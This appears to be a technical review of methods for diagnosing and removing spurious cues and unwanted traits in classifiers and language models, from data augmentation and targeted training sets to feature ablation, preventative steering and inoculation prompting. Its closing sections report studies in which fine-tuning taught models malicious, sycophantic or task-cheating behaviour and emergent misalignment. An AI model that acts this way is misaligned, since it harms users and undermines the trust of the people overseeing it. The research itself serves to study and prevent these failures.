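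Han and Tsvetkov also limited the share of training examples with a known cue to between 5% and 50%. Their results only partly support their conclusion that 5% to 20% is enough to beat the baselines. On sentence length, influence tuning scored 78.2% with 5% of the labels, just below adversarial training with all of them, and needed 10% to beat it. On the main-verb task, influence tuning scored 81.7% with 5% and 80.5% with 10%, both below adversarial training, and needed 20% to beat it. These scores are averages that leave out runs that failed to learn the training data.

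### When the diagnosis misses a cue

Most of these experiments have only one cue of interest. Real data usually contain several, and removing one can make a model depend more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) described this problem and introduced UrbanCars. When Alavi ran JTT on UrbanCars, it eliminated the loss of accuracy on photos with a misleading background, so a developer who had diagnosed only the background would have called the run a success. But the loss on photos with a misleading object rose to 16.4 points.

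Alavi explains the effect with a simple mathematical model. A classifier adds up evidence from the feature that should matter, the *core*, and from several cues. Each has a *salience* $s$, which for a feature that agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The developer removes a cue's usefulness by editing the training examples so that the cue takes a random value, and Alavi calls such a cue *covered*. The classifier is right if this margin is positive:

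$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{cues that fit}}s_j-\sum_{\text{cues that mislead}}s_j$$

Both sums include only the cues that are not covered. Suppose that in a set of bird photos the visible shape of the bird agrees with the label 88% of the time, the background 92% and a watermark 82%. Their saliences are about 2, 2.5 and 1.5, which gives these margins for photos in which the bird's shape is clear:

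| Photo | No cue covered | Watermark covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both cues mislead | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

At first, the classifier gets photos with a misleading background right, because the watermark and the bird's shape together outweigh the background. With the watermark covered, it begins to fail on these photos, but the lowest margin in the table still improves from −2 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, covering another cue can lower accuracy on particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy when the groups include every combination of misleading cues. A benchmark that tests one misleading cue at a time can therefore show a loss even when the true worst case improves.

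The last column shows that a developer doesn't always need to find every cue. Covering the background is enough here, because the core's salience of 2 exceeds the watermark's 1.5. In general, the developer can cover the most salient cues first and stop once the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining cues.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the classifier is linear, that the features are independent of one another once the label is fixed, and that every training example goes through an edit that changes only the intended cues. To test whether the pattern holds for real networks, Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds photos as a second cue and retrained a large image network. The table shows accuracy for two of the groups and for the worst group.

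| Cues covered | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering either cue made the network less accurate when the other cue misled it, as the model predicts, but improved its accuracy on the worst group. In an experiment with eight artificial cues, covering four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four misled. In simulations, editing only half of the training examples weakened the effect considerably.

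### When the edits themselves are faulty

An automatic editor can damage the core, for instance by turning a duck into a sparrow while keeping the label "waterbird". Developers use a second model to reject such edits, but it will accept some of them by mistake. If $\delta$ is the share of accepted edits that are faulty, the classifier in Alavi's model stays right in every group as long as

$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

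where $p$ is now the share of examples in which the core agrees with the label, $R$ is the total salience of the cues that are not covered, and $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. In the example with three saliences, the limit is about 8% when only the background is covered and 50% when both cues are. A developer who has missed a cue therefore needs much more reliable edits.

The Waterbirds experiment supports the general pattern. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits faulty reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The exact limits that Alavi had calculated beforehand were too high. A formula that accounts for the smaller number of waterbirds fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them. The theory also predicts that, with noise-free training data, a single faulty edit can make some classifiers ignore the core completely. This happened in a simulation with 1,000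 examples, but an image network's accuracy on four artificial cues declined gradually.

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called Peel, which measures how much each candidate edit shifts the network's score, has a sample of the accepted edits checked, and retrains the network on the edits that pass. Measuring the score matters when several cues support the same answer. In the experiment with eight cues, changing one rarely changed the answer because the others still supported it. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight.

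On the Waterbirds photos with a watermark, Peel scored 98.2%, the same as full coverage, while randomly chosen edits with the same budget scored 76.3%. Ordinary training scored 66.5%, so random edits gained 9.8 points without a diagnosis, and Peel gained a further 21.9 with one. Peel's check removed edits that pasted in the wrong bird, but the random edits probably included some. Peel scored 85.6% without the check, so some of the 21.9 points may be due to the check rather than to knowing the cue.

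A version of Peel also forms its own hypotheses by comparing the network's mistakes with examples it classifies confidently. It correctly named the background, the watermark and the extra object in UrbanCars. When it could choose from the exact edits used to make the benchmarks, it reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, more than Group DRO or last-layer retraining. When an image generator had to make the edits, the scores fell to 80.0% and 72.0%, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. On CelebA, it correctly identified gender as the cue, but the image generator couldn't make the edits needed, and the score was 42.8%, slightly below ordinary training's 44.8%.

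### From classifiers to language models

The evidence on text comes from classifiers that choose among a few fixed labels. A language model that writes free text has no fixed labels, so it is harder to say which examples belong to the same group or when a cue misleads. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Two classes and ten yes-or-no cues make 2,048 groups, or about two examples per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. Group DRO also requires a list of the cues, and nobody had one before training Tülu 3, which acquired habits tied to unusual vocabulary, LaTeX, page layout and the form of a question.

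The warning about incomplete diagnoses seems more likely to carry over to language models, since they have many other cues to use instead. The same is true of the warning about memorisation, because fine-tuning sets are often small enough for a large model to memorise. The classifier experiments give a reason to check for both problems, but the size of any effect in a language model remains unknown.

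Pretraining may make the repair easier. Retraining only the last layer with Peel's edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on Waterbirds with a watermark, where the network had already learned general image features. On the four artificial cues, where the network started from scratch, it gave 19.0%, because the network had never learned to recognise the animals properly. Language models start fine-tuning with much relevant knowledge, so retraining may only need to change how they use it. But pretraining can also supply the unwanted habit, as Rosser and Lee found with bold text, and then a correct label for every fine-tuning example is little help in finding where the habit came from.

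Alavi's one text experiment gives another reason for caution. A model trained on MultiNLI was tested on HANS, where common shortcuts lead to wrong answers. It scored 59.0% after ordinary training, 64.7% when all twelve kinds of rewriting were used to vary the training sentences, and 62.4% when Peel selected among them, or 62.8% when Peel formed its own hypotheses. The rewrites were ready-made and a developer could apply all of them, so there was little to gain from knowing which ones mattered.

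## Equal budgets: targeted data against generic data

When the training budget is fixed, each example aimed at a diagnosed failure replaces another example, so the choice of data matters more than it does when a developer can use everything. A fair test compares a model trained on targeted data with a matched control trained on the same amount of generic data.

### Edits that change the right answer

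*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, made an early comparison of this kind. Crowd workers edited film reviews to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive, changing as little else as possible. They did the same for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MultiNLI. Contrast sets use such edits to test a model, but this study added them to the training data, a method called *counterfactual augmentation*. Any text the editor leaves unchanged then appears with both labels, so it can't predict either. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

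An edited example takes more work to produce than an ordinary one, so it needs to improve the model more. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman compared training sets of similar size and found that models trained with edited examples generalised no better than models trained on ordinary ones, and could be less robust on difficult test examples.

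Joshi and He offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). Suppose a negative review calls a film "dull" and adds that half the audience left early. An editor replaces "dull" with "gripping" and leaves the rest. The detail about people leaving now appears in both a negative and a positive review, so the classifier learns to ignore it, although it is good evidence about the film. Edits can also strengthen an unwanted cue. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to make one sentence contradict another, but it ties negation even more closely to contradiction. Joshi and He conclude that the edits were too similar to one another. The editors changed words that mattered but missed others. Alavi's 2026 image experiments had a related problem when the edits covered only one of several cues.

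### Finding where a model fails without finding out why

Many recent studies choose their data using less information than those editors had. They *locate* a failure by finding the inputs, skills or points in a response where errors are most common. *Explaining* a failure means identifying what produces the errors and testing that claim. For example, a developer who notices that most of a bird classifier's errors are on waterbirds pictured on land has located the failure. If the developer then swaps the backgrounds and sees the answers change, they have at least partly explained it.

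Knowing where a model fails can be enough to choose new data. If a model often misclassifies waterbirds on land, more photos of them may help whatever the cause of the errors. So if those photos help more than generic ones, that supports the claim about where the model fails but is little evidence of why.

*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted and generic training data for answering questions about charts. The benchmark separates the steps of using a chart's legend: reading the legend, connecting each entry to the right line or bar (binding), extracting a value, and reasoning about it. Qwen3-8B did well at reading legends but much worse at the later steps. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of it with the same training budget, one on random items from their generator and the other on items chosen from the model's weakest areas, mainly binding and value extraction.

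| Test | No fine-tuning | Random items | Weakest areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LegendBench questions | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Reading the legend | 75.5% | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Binding | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Value extraction | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| ChartQA, a separate benchmark | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

Training on random items raised the overall score by 6.5 points, compared with 9.7 for targeted items, so targeting accounted for about a third of the gain. Its clearest benefit was in binding. With targeted items, value extraction, the other main target, improved only 1.7 points more than with random items, and reasoning improved 3 points less.

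On ChartQA, training on random items lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while training on targeted ones raised it by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that targeting improved the underlying ability, not just performance on their own kind of question. A half-point gain is weak evidence, because they report no repeated runs or error bars. They also don't give the number of training examples, so the benefit per example is unknown.

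The same paper explains one failure with a counterfactual probe. The researchers reordered the legend entries without changing the rest of the chart, then asked Qwen3.5-27B questions whose answer was a series' visual rank. Accuracy was 58% when an entry's position in the legend matched that rank and 30% when it didn't. In the mismatched charts, 36% of the answers gave the legend position instead. Training on shuffled legends would target this cue directly. Comparing that with training on the weakest areas would show whether knowing why a model fails helps more than knowing only where it fails. The fine-tuning study did not include such a run.

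### Searching for text with the phrases that precede failure

The targeted pretraining of Wang and Chen also relies on locating failures. To find the phrases that precede them, the researchers collect the model's responses from a first run of reinforcement learning. For each short phrase $g$, they calculate

$$a(g)=\Pr[\text{correct answer}\mid\text{the response contains } g]$$

The researchers discard rare phrases and near-duplicates, then rank the rest by $a(g)$, lowest first. They search OLMo2's open training corpora for between 4 and 20 of the worst phrases and extract about 2,000 tokens around each match, usually up to a total of 35 million tokens. For the control before mid-training, they search for "1", "first" and "step 1".

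The phrases do appear more often in incorrect responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they appeared in about 7% of OLMo2-1B's later responses. Those responses were correct 24% of the time, and the others 44%. Wang and Chen state that the phrases mark these failures and do not cause them. Inserting a phrase into a response and measuring the effect would test this, but they leave that for future work.

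Targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings. The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning for some of these settings. The mixture combines mathematics, common-sense and knowledge questions.

| Model and task | No extra text | Control | Targeted | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, before mid-training | 37.4% | 36.2% | 38.2% | +2.0 |
| OLMo2-1B, GSM8K, after mid-training | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.6% | +0.6 |
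| OLMo2-1B, mixture, before mid-training | 43.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | +0.5 |
| OLMo2-1B, mixture, after mid-training | 52.6% | 49.5% | 51.5% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.5% | 73.0% | 75.4% | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture | 72.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixture | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.5% | −0.9 |

If each setting were a coin toss, ten or more wins out of eleven would happen about 0.6% of the time. The settings are not independent, because they share corpora and controls. One of the wins also needed 100 million tokens. Even so, the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single row. Only the two GSM8K rows for OLMo2-1B are averages over three reinforcement learning runs.

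Before mid-training, the three targeted runs scored 39.2%, 38.9% and 36.5% on GSM8K, and the three control runs scored 35.6%, 35.8% and 37.1%. Wang and Chen put the 2.0-point lead at about two standard deviations. More than half of that lead comes from the control runs scoring lower than training with no extra text. The targeted runs gained 0.8 points over no extra text, which is within the noise.

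Wang and Chen conclude that targeting is worthwhile only before mid-training. The GSM8K results fit this, but on the mixture the targeted text's lead over the control was larger after mid-training than before. In that case, both kinds of text left the model worse than no extra text, and the targeted text did less harm. A developer therefore needs to compare targeted text with the control to learn whether the targeting worked, and with the unchanged pipeline to decide whether to use it.

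Whether targeted text does better than random text also depends on the size of the budget. On eight mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5% before reinforcement learning. With 35 million tokens, targeted text raised this average to 40.5% and random text lowered it to 33.4%. With a billion tokens, targeted text lowered it to 18.8% and random text to 28.5%. The targeted corpus came from a few search phrases, so it may have been too narrow for a billion tokens.

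The control uses as much data as the targeted run, but the data probably differs in subject. Searching for phrases such as "solve it correctly" is likely to find more worked mathematics than searching for "first", so some of the advantage may come from extra mathematics. Two further runs on the released OLMo2-1B test this. The first used 35 million tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a curated collection of mathematical web pages, and scored 60.7% on GSM8K, about the same as the 60.6% from targeted text. Wang and Chen think that using a good corpus on the right subject takes fewer resources when one already exists. The second run used phrases from the model's most successful responses as search terms and reached only 59.4%. This suggests that the failure phrases are somewhat useful as search terms, although the difference of 1.2 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

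### Missing skills and unproductive habits

In the first run before mid-training, the control improved recovery almost as much as the targeted text did. Responses containing the failure phrases were correct 25.7% of the time without extra text, 28.7% with the control and 29.2% with targeted text. The phrases appeared in 5.7%, 6.7% and 10.6% of practice responses, respectively. These results don't fit theLLM diagnosis as an explanation for the gain, because the model should then have improved mainly where it used to fail.

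The effect on total accuracy can be worked out by splitting it into responses with a failure phrase and responses without one. If $q$ is the share with a phrase, then

$$A=q\,A_{\text{phrase}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Accuracy on the practice problems was 42.4% without extra text and 43.7% with targeted text. By the equation, $A_{\text{other}}$ rose from 43.4% to 45.4%. Had it stayed at 43.4%, the changes in the failure responses alone would have lowered total accuracy to 41.9%, because there were more of them and they were still usually wrong. In this accounting, the whole gain comes from responses without a failure phrase. The calculation doesn't show why those responses improved, and some harder questions may have moved from one group to the other. It does support Wang and Chen's decision not to credit the gain to the diagnosed failures alone.

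They distinguish *unproductive behaviours*, such as rechecking an answer and then going in circles, from *missing skills*, such as inverting a matrix. The table shows how often responses containing some of the phrases were correct.

| Model | Phrase | Before | After extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | "Let's recheck" | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | "there's a mistake" | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | "convert the given matrix to" | 0% | 4.3% |
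| Qwen3-1.7B | "use Coulomb's" | 0% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | "the inverse of A" | 0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | "Then, the derivative of" | 0% | 62.1% |

The explanation in *Where RL Breaks* is that inverting a matrix has a definite correct procedure, which a text can supply. Rechecking helps only if the model also has information about what went wrong on the question at hand, which a text about another question can't provide.

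This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The comparison has no control run for the phrases about skills. The phrase "the inverse of A" also went from appearing in 56 responses to 2,219, so the later figure mostly covers new uses. When Wang and Chen trained Qwen3-4B on text found with the model's own failure phrases, accuracy on responses containing any of those phrases fell from 41.2% to 37.0% with one set and from 36.7% to 31.9% with another. The large improvements for individual skills therefore don't reliably predict what targeted text will do.

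### Large gains without a fair control

Some studies report much larger gains from targeted data but do not isolate the effect of targeting. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains one model, the auditor, to find weaknesses in another that answers questions about images. The auditor writes questions and requests altered images, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the target model's answer differs from the one that several other models agree on. After training, 91.1% of the auditor's attempts exposed a genuine error in PaliGemma2-3B, compared with 21.4% when the researchers only prompted it to write difficult questions.

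They then trained PaliGemma2-3B on its usual data plus an equal number of the auditor's examples. Accuracy on questions about diagrams rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, and results on seven other tasks improved too. But the baseline used only the usual data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of doubling the dataset.

For Gemma3-4B, Liu and colleagues ran a partial control using the same original images, with questions from the untrained model where an image had none. Training on the control data raised the average score on the seven benchmarks scored in percentages by 0.9 points, while training on the auditor's data raised it by 5.6. The gap is large, but the auditor's data also contained newly generated and edited images, and the researchers audited and retrained the model twice. The labels may also differ, since the auditor's method relies on agreement among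 several models and the paper does not state where the control's answers came from. If the small target model supplied them, some of the 5.6 points could come from learning other models' answers. A fair control would use the untrained auditor with the same image generators, the same source of answers and the same number of examples.

The labels are imperfect. In a manual check of 1,000 cases where the target disagreed with the other models, the target was wrong in 81.3%. Both answers were acceptable in 11.5%, and the image did not contain the answer in the remaining 7.2%.

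*Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares repairing a dataset with debugging software. The researchers extract three things from textbooks and similar documents in 16 disciplines: concepts, relations between concepts, and chains of reasoning that use both. They make training examples from the concepts and relations, and test questions from the chains. When a model fails a question, their system classifies the failure as a missing concept or a reasoning problem, and writes new training examples about the parts of the chain involved.

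After this repair, all nine models improved on average, by between 0.8 and 32.7 points. The largest gain, for Llama-3.1-8B, is easy to misread because that model could not follow the answer format before the repair, which left it at 30.4% on four-option questions, close to guessing. The four Qwen3 models gained between 0.8 and 3.7 points. These results compare each model before and after the repair, without a run that adds the same number of examples chosen without a diagnosis.

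In a separate comparison that matched the amount of data, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples per discipline, generated by their system or by one of three others. With 1,000 examples from their system, the model scored 68.7%, slightly above the best result from the other systems, which was 68.1% with 2,000. But the systems also differ in how they write examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the diagnosis. Their system also has an advantage because it diagnoses the model's errors on the same benchmark that later measures the improvement. The training examples don't repeat the test questions, but they cover the concepts behind the ones the model got wrong. Diagnosing failures on one half of the questions and testing on the other would remove this advantage.

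### When concentration looks like targeting

Even a random set of the same size can be an inadequate control. A targeted set usually concentrates on a few kinds of example, while a random set covers many, so the two differ in concentration as well as in what they target. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) separates these differences for models that outline camouflaged animals in photos.

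Labelled photos of this kind are expensive, so the researchers used an image generator to add new backgrounds around cut-out animals. They had 4,447 labelled training images and a budget of 1,000 more. To choose the 1,000, they sorted 4,040 unlabelled real photos into 75 clusters and measured how uncertain the model was about each cluster. They then chose more images resembling the clusters the model was uncertain about. For the control, they chose 1,000 images at random.

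Models trained on targeted images scored an average of 0.0024 higher than models trained on random ones, over eight training runs each, on a quality scale from 0 to 1 where these models reach about 0.70. This was below the threshold the researchers had set for counting a difference, which was twice the standard deviation between runs, here 0.0069. A later calculation puts the true difference between −0.0020 and +0.0067. That range allows for a small benefit but rules out one as large as 0.0142, the improvement the researchers had reproduced for the published method they built on.

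Poor targeting could explain this, because the model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with its actual errors (rank correlation 0.24). Dobhal and Singh therefore replaced the uncertainty scores with each cluster's true error on the test set, which no developer would have. The lead over random images was 0.0008 in three runs, which is not a detectable gain. Perhaps the clusters were too broad, or new backgrounds didn't supply what the model lacked.

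The extra images had also displaced existing ones, because the number of training steps was fixed. Lengthening training to fit the extra images left a lead of 0.0014, again within the noise.

In the most informative control, the researchers shuffled the uncertainty scores among the clusters, which kept the budget just as uneven but no longer matched it to the model's uncertainty. A classifier could tell both the targeted set and the shuffled set from a random one. So the targeted set was distinctive because its budget was concentrated, not because of which clusters received it. Reversing the scores, so that most of the budget went to the clusters where the model was least uncertain, gave the highest average in all four combinations of model and test set, though the margins were within the noise.

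The *LegendBench* study would benefit from the same kind of control. Its random items covered every skill, while its targeted items emphasised two. A third run concentrated on two other skills would show whether the choice of skills mattered. Wang and Chen ran something close to this control when they searched with phrases from successful responses, because that search also used a small set of phrases, but the wrong ones.

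### Testing a suspected cause before training on it

Training based on a wrong diagnosis can make a model worse. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model diagnoses another model's errors, chooses training data and runs the training. In one run, the system found that 4% of responses were cut off at the length limit and trained the model to write shorter ones, but accuracy fell. Truncation was not the main limit on the score.

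Their system now tests an uncertain cause before any training. If the suspected cause lies in the settings, such as the length limit, the prompt format or the way a program extracts the answer, the system removes it and runs the failed examples again. An example counts as recovered only if its answer becomes correct. The importance of problem $p$ is then

$$I(p)=\sum_{x\in E_p}w_x r_x$$

where $E_p$ is the set of tested failures attributed to the problem, $w_x$ is the weight of example $x$ in the final score, and $r_x$ is 1 if the example recovers and 0 if it doesn't.

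Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model's responses to 20 of them, or 4%, are cut off. The developer raises the length limit and 3 of the 20 become correct. Truncation accounts for only 0.6 percentage points of lost accuracy, because the model would have got the other 17 wrong anyway. Training every response to be shorter, including the 480 that already fitted, could easily lower the score by more than that. To look for such side effects, the system also reruns up to 16 examples that were correct before the change.

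For a suspected lack of ability, the system draws up to eight responses to each failed question and checks whether any is correct. This test is weaker because eight random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time, so a correct response may only reflect luck. Yao and colleagues also caution that finding one doesn't prove a unique cause or guarantee that training will help. Still, the truncation test does more than locate a failure, since it changes the suspected cause and measures the result.

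To measure how much this diagnosis helps, they replaced it with an unstructured summary of the errors and let the language model decide what to fix. Every run had the same limit of 24 hours on eight GPUs or three rounds of training. Averaged over six tasks and two runs each, Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct improved from 47.4% to 59.0% with the full system and to 51.9% with the summary, so the diagnosis appears to add 7.1 points. This test compares the diagnosis with a less careful one, not with generic data, and the runs also differed in the amount and kind of data they used.

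A narrower test kept the error analysis but ranked problems by how many errors they involved instead of by how many of those errors recovered. The average was 56.9%, so ranking by recovery contributed about 2.1 of the 7.1 points. If these runs varied as much as those of the full system, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.8 points, which leaves the 2.1-point contribution less certain than the clear 7.1-point difference.

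Once it has chosen a problem, the system uses gradients to compare possible training sets, much as TracIn does to score examples. It calculates

$$S=\cos(g_{\text{new}},g_{\text{fix}})+\min_j\min\big(0,\cos(g_{\text{new}},g_{\text{keep},j})\big)$$

where $g_{\text{new}}$ is the average gradient of the proposed training examples, $g_{\text{fix}}$ that of the corrected answers, and $g_{\text{keep},j}$ that of questions in category $j$ that the model already answers correctly. A dataset with a similarity of 0.30 to the fix and −0.10 to one protected category scores 0.20. One with a similarity of 0.25 and no conflict scores 0.25, so it ranks higher. Choosing without this score lowered the six-task average to 56.2%.

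Even well-targeted data doesn't make other data unnecessary. In one 100-hour run on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the system replaced a broad mixture of 69,900 examples with 36,299, most of them aimed at specific errors, and accuracy fell. It then went back to the earlier model and added about 23,750 targeted examples to the full mixture. Accuracy eventually reached 85.2% after the system added examples in which the model checks its own work. A further round aimed more narrowly at exact counting and word choice lowered accuracy to 83.0%.

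## Fixing the model's internal representations

New training data changes a model's internal representations only indirectly. A developer can also edit the representations directly, or restrict how fine-tuning changes them, but must first name the unwanted trait or locate the part of the network responsible for it. Researchers can test whether the diagnosis matters by repeating the fix with the wrong trait, a random direction or a random location.

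### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

If the cue and the right answer agree in every training example, there are no exceptions to give more weight to, and more data from the same source can't supply any. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation by training a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell whether a short professional biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman.

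Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Sparse autoencoders split the model's activations into features, and the developer estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's answers.
2. A person looks at texts in which each influential feature is active and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The developer ablates the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, the developer fine-tunes the classifier again on the same biased data.

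For the first step, Marks and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its strength by a gradient, as in the earlier method for scoring input tokens. Here, though, they added up gradients from ten points between zero and that strength. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the answers matched the person's gender, so a classifier that didn't use gender would score 50%.

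| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

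SHIFT did better than concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of the worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, and it needed no extra labelled biographies. Retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label, presumably because the classifier had lost most of its access to gender.

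The person's judgements also did at least as well as using gender labels to choose features. But none of these comparisons involved ablating 55 of the 67 features at random, which would measure more directly what the judgements contributed. The people judging the features had also planted the cue, and gender is easy to recognise in a biography. SHIFT may do worse with a cue that nobody expects, or one that the autoencoders fail to capture.

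### Blocking or supplying a trait during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a language model from learning an unwanted concept. The developer chooses directions in the activations that represent the concept. Throughout fine-tuning, CAFT removes the part of each activation that lies along those directions, using the same kind of projection as amnesic probing, and blocks the corresponding part of the gradients. The model therefore can't use those directions to fit the training data, although it may find others.

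Preventative steering, proposed by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in the same year, supplies the trait instead of blocking it. It uses a *persona vector*, the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that show its opposite:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

As Lambert explains, software can automatically extract such a vector, $v$, from a description of the trait in words. During fine-tuning, the developer adds $\epsilon v$ to the activations at one layer, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and stops adding it after training.

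Pushing a model towards a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the training data fit best when the activation along $v$ is 3, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises it to 3. If the developer adds 2, the total is already 3 and the model has nothing to learn in this direction. If the developer adds 4, training lowers the model's own activation to −1, so the finished model has less of the trait than it started with.

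Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Shifting the Gradient* when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice. The model's activation along the "evil" vector rose by 5.7 without a defence and fell by 7.0 with preventative steering. Another model rated how evil the responses were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 91.7 without a defence and 33.3 with preventative steering.

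To measure how much preventative steering also suppresses a harmless trait, Grant and colleagues rewrote all the malicious responses in capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn the capitals. The undefended model's responses were 99.4% capitals, compared with 50.8% under preventative steering. Stronger steering lowered the evil score as far as 2.8 but also blocked the capitals. A developer therefore has to measure what else the model fails to learn, as well as whether the unwanted trait has gone.

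Another of their experiments suggests a weakness in blocking a single direction. When they removed the part of the gradient along the evil vector throughout the network, without steering, the model still scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training of the same length. Forcing that part to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, while doing the same along a random direction had no such effect. So the evil direction matters, but the model can acquire the trait without any gradient along it. This isn't a direct test of CAFT, which also changes the activations and can block several directions.

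Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested CAFT in nine settings where the same data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the model was supposed to learn to speak French from examples that also contained dangerous sports advice. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But the results varied greatly between settings, and Riché and colleagues chose the directions differently from CAFT's inventors. Their random and wrong-trait controls tested their own method, not CAFT, so the results don't show how much CAFT depends on choosing the right direction.

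### Naming the right trait in a prompt

A developer can supply the trait without access to the model's activations. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leaves the responses unchanged, and omits the instruction when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

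Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with a planted cue. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. A training prompt describing the correlation recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue, and specific descriptions worked better than vague ones. Prompts that attributed the higher scores to food or shoe size did much worse, so the prompt had to name the right cue.

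Grant and colleagues ran similar controls for both prompts and vectors. The table shows how much of the undefended model's evil score remained.

| Trait in the vector or prompt | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 36% | 34% |
| Sycophancy | 95% | 66% |
| None (random vector or sentence) | 98% | 97% |
| None (neutral instruction) | – | 95% |

Grant and colleagues drew the evil prompts at random from a set of three. A single fixed evil prompt removed nearly all of the trait, so the table understates the advantage of naming the right trait. The sycophancy figure for prompts is an average of evil scores that ranged from 12.1 to 84.0, depending on the wording. A developer who happened to use the best sycophancy prompt would have fixed the model based on the wrong diagnosis.

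A failed prompt doesn't disprove a diagnosis either. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues used prompts to reduce a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers to mathematics problems. One prompt told the model to treat the user's solution as correct, and it became much less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond". They recommend first testing how strongly a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in the original model. In four settings, this test predicted how well the prompt would work in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, but it failed for a base model that ignored the instructions.

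### How specific the diagnosis has to be

A general description can be enough when the unwanted trait is general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied the method to emergent misalignment in a separate study whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on unusual tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

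For insecure code, a more specific prompt about subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code without mentioning errors did not. So the developer didn't need to know which description best matched the model's representation of the problem, but the description had to include something wrong with the responses.

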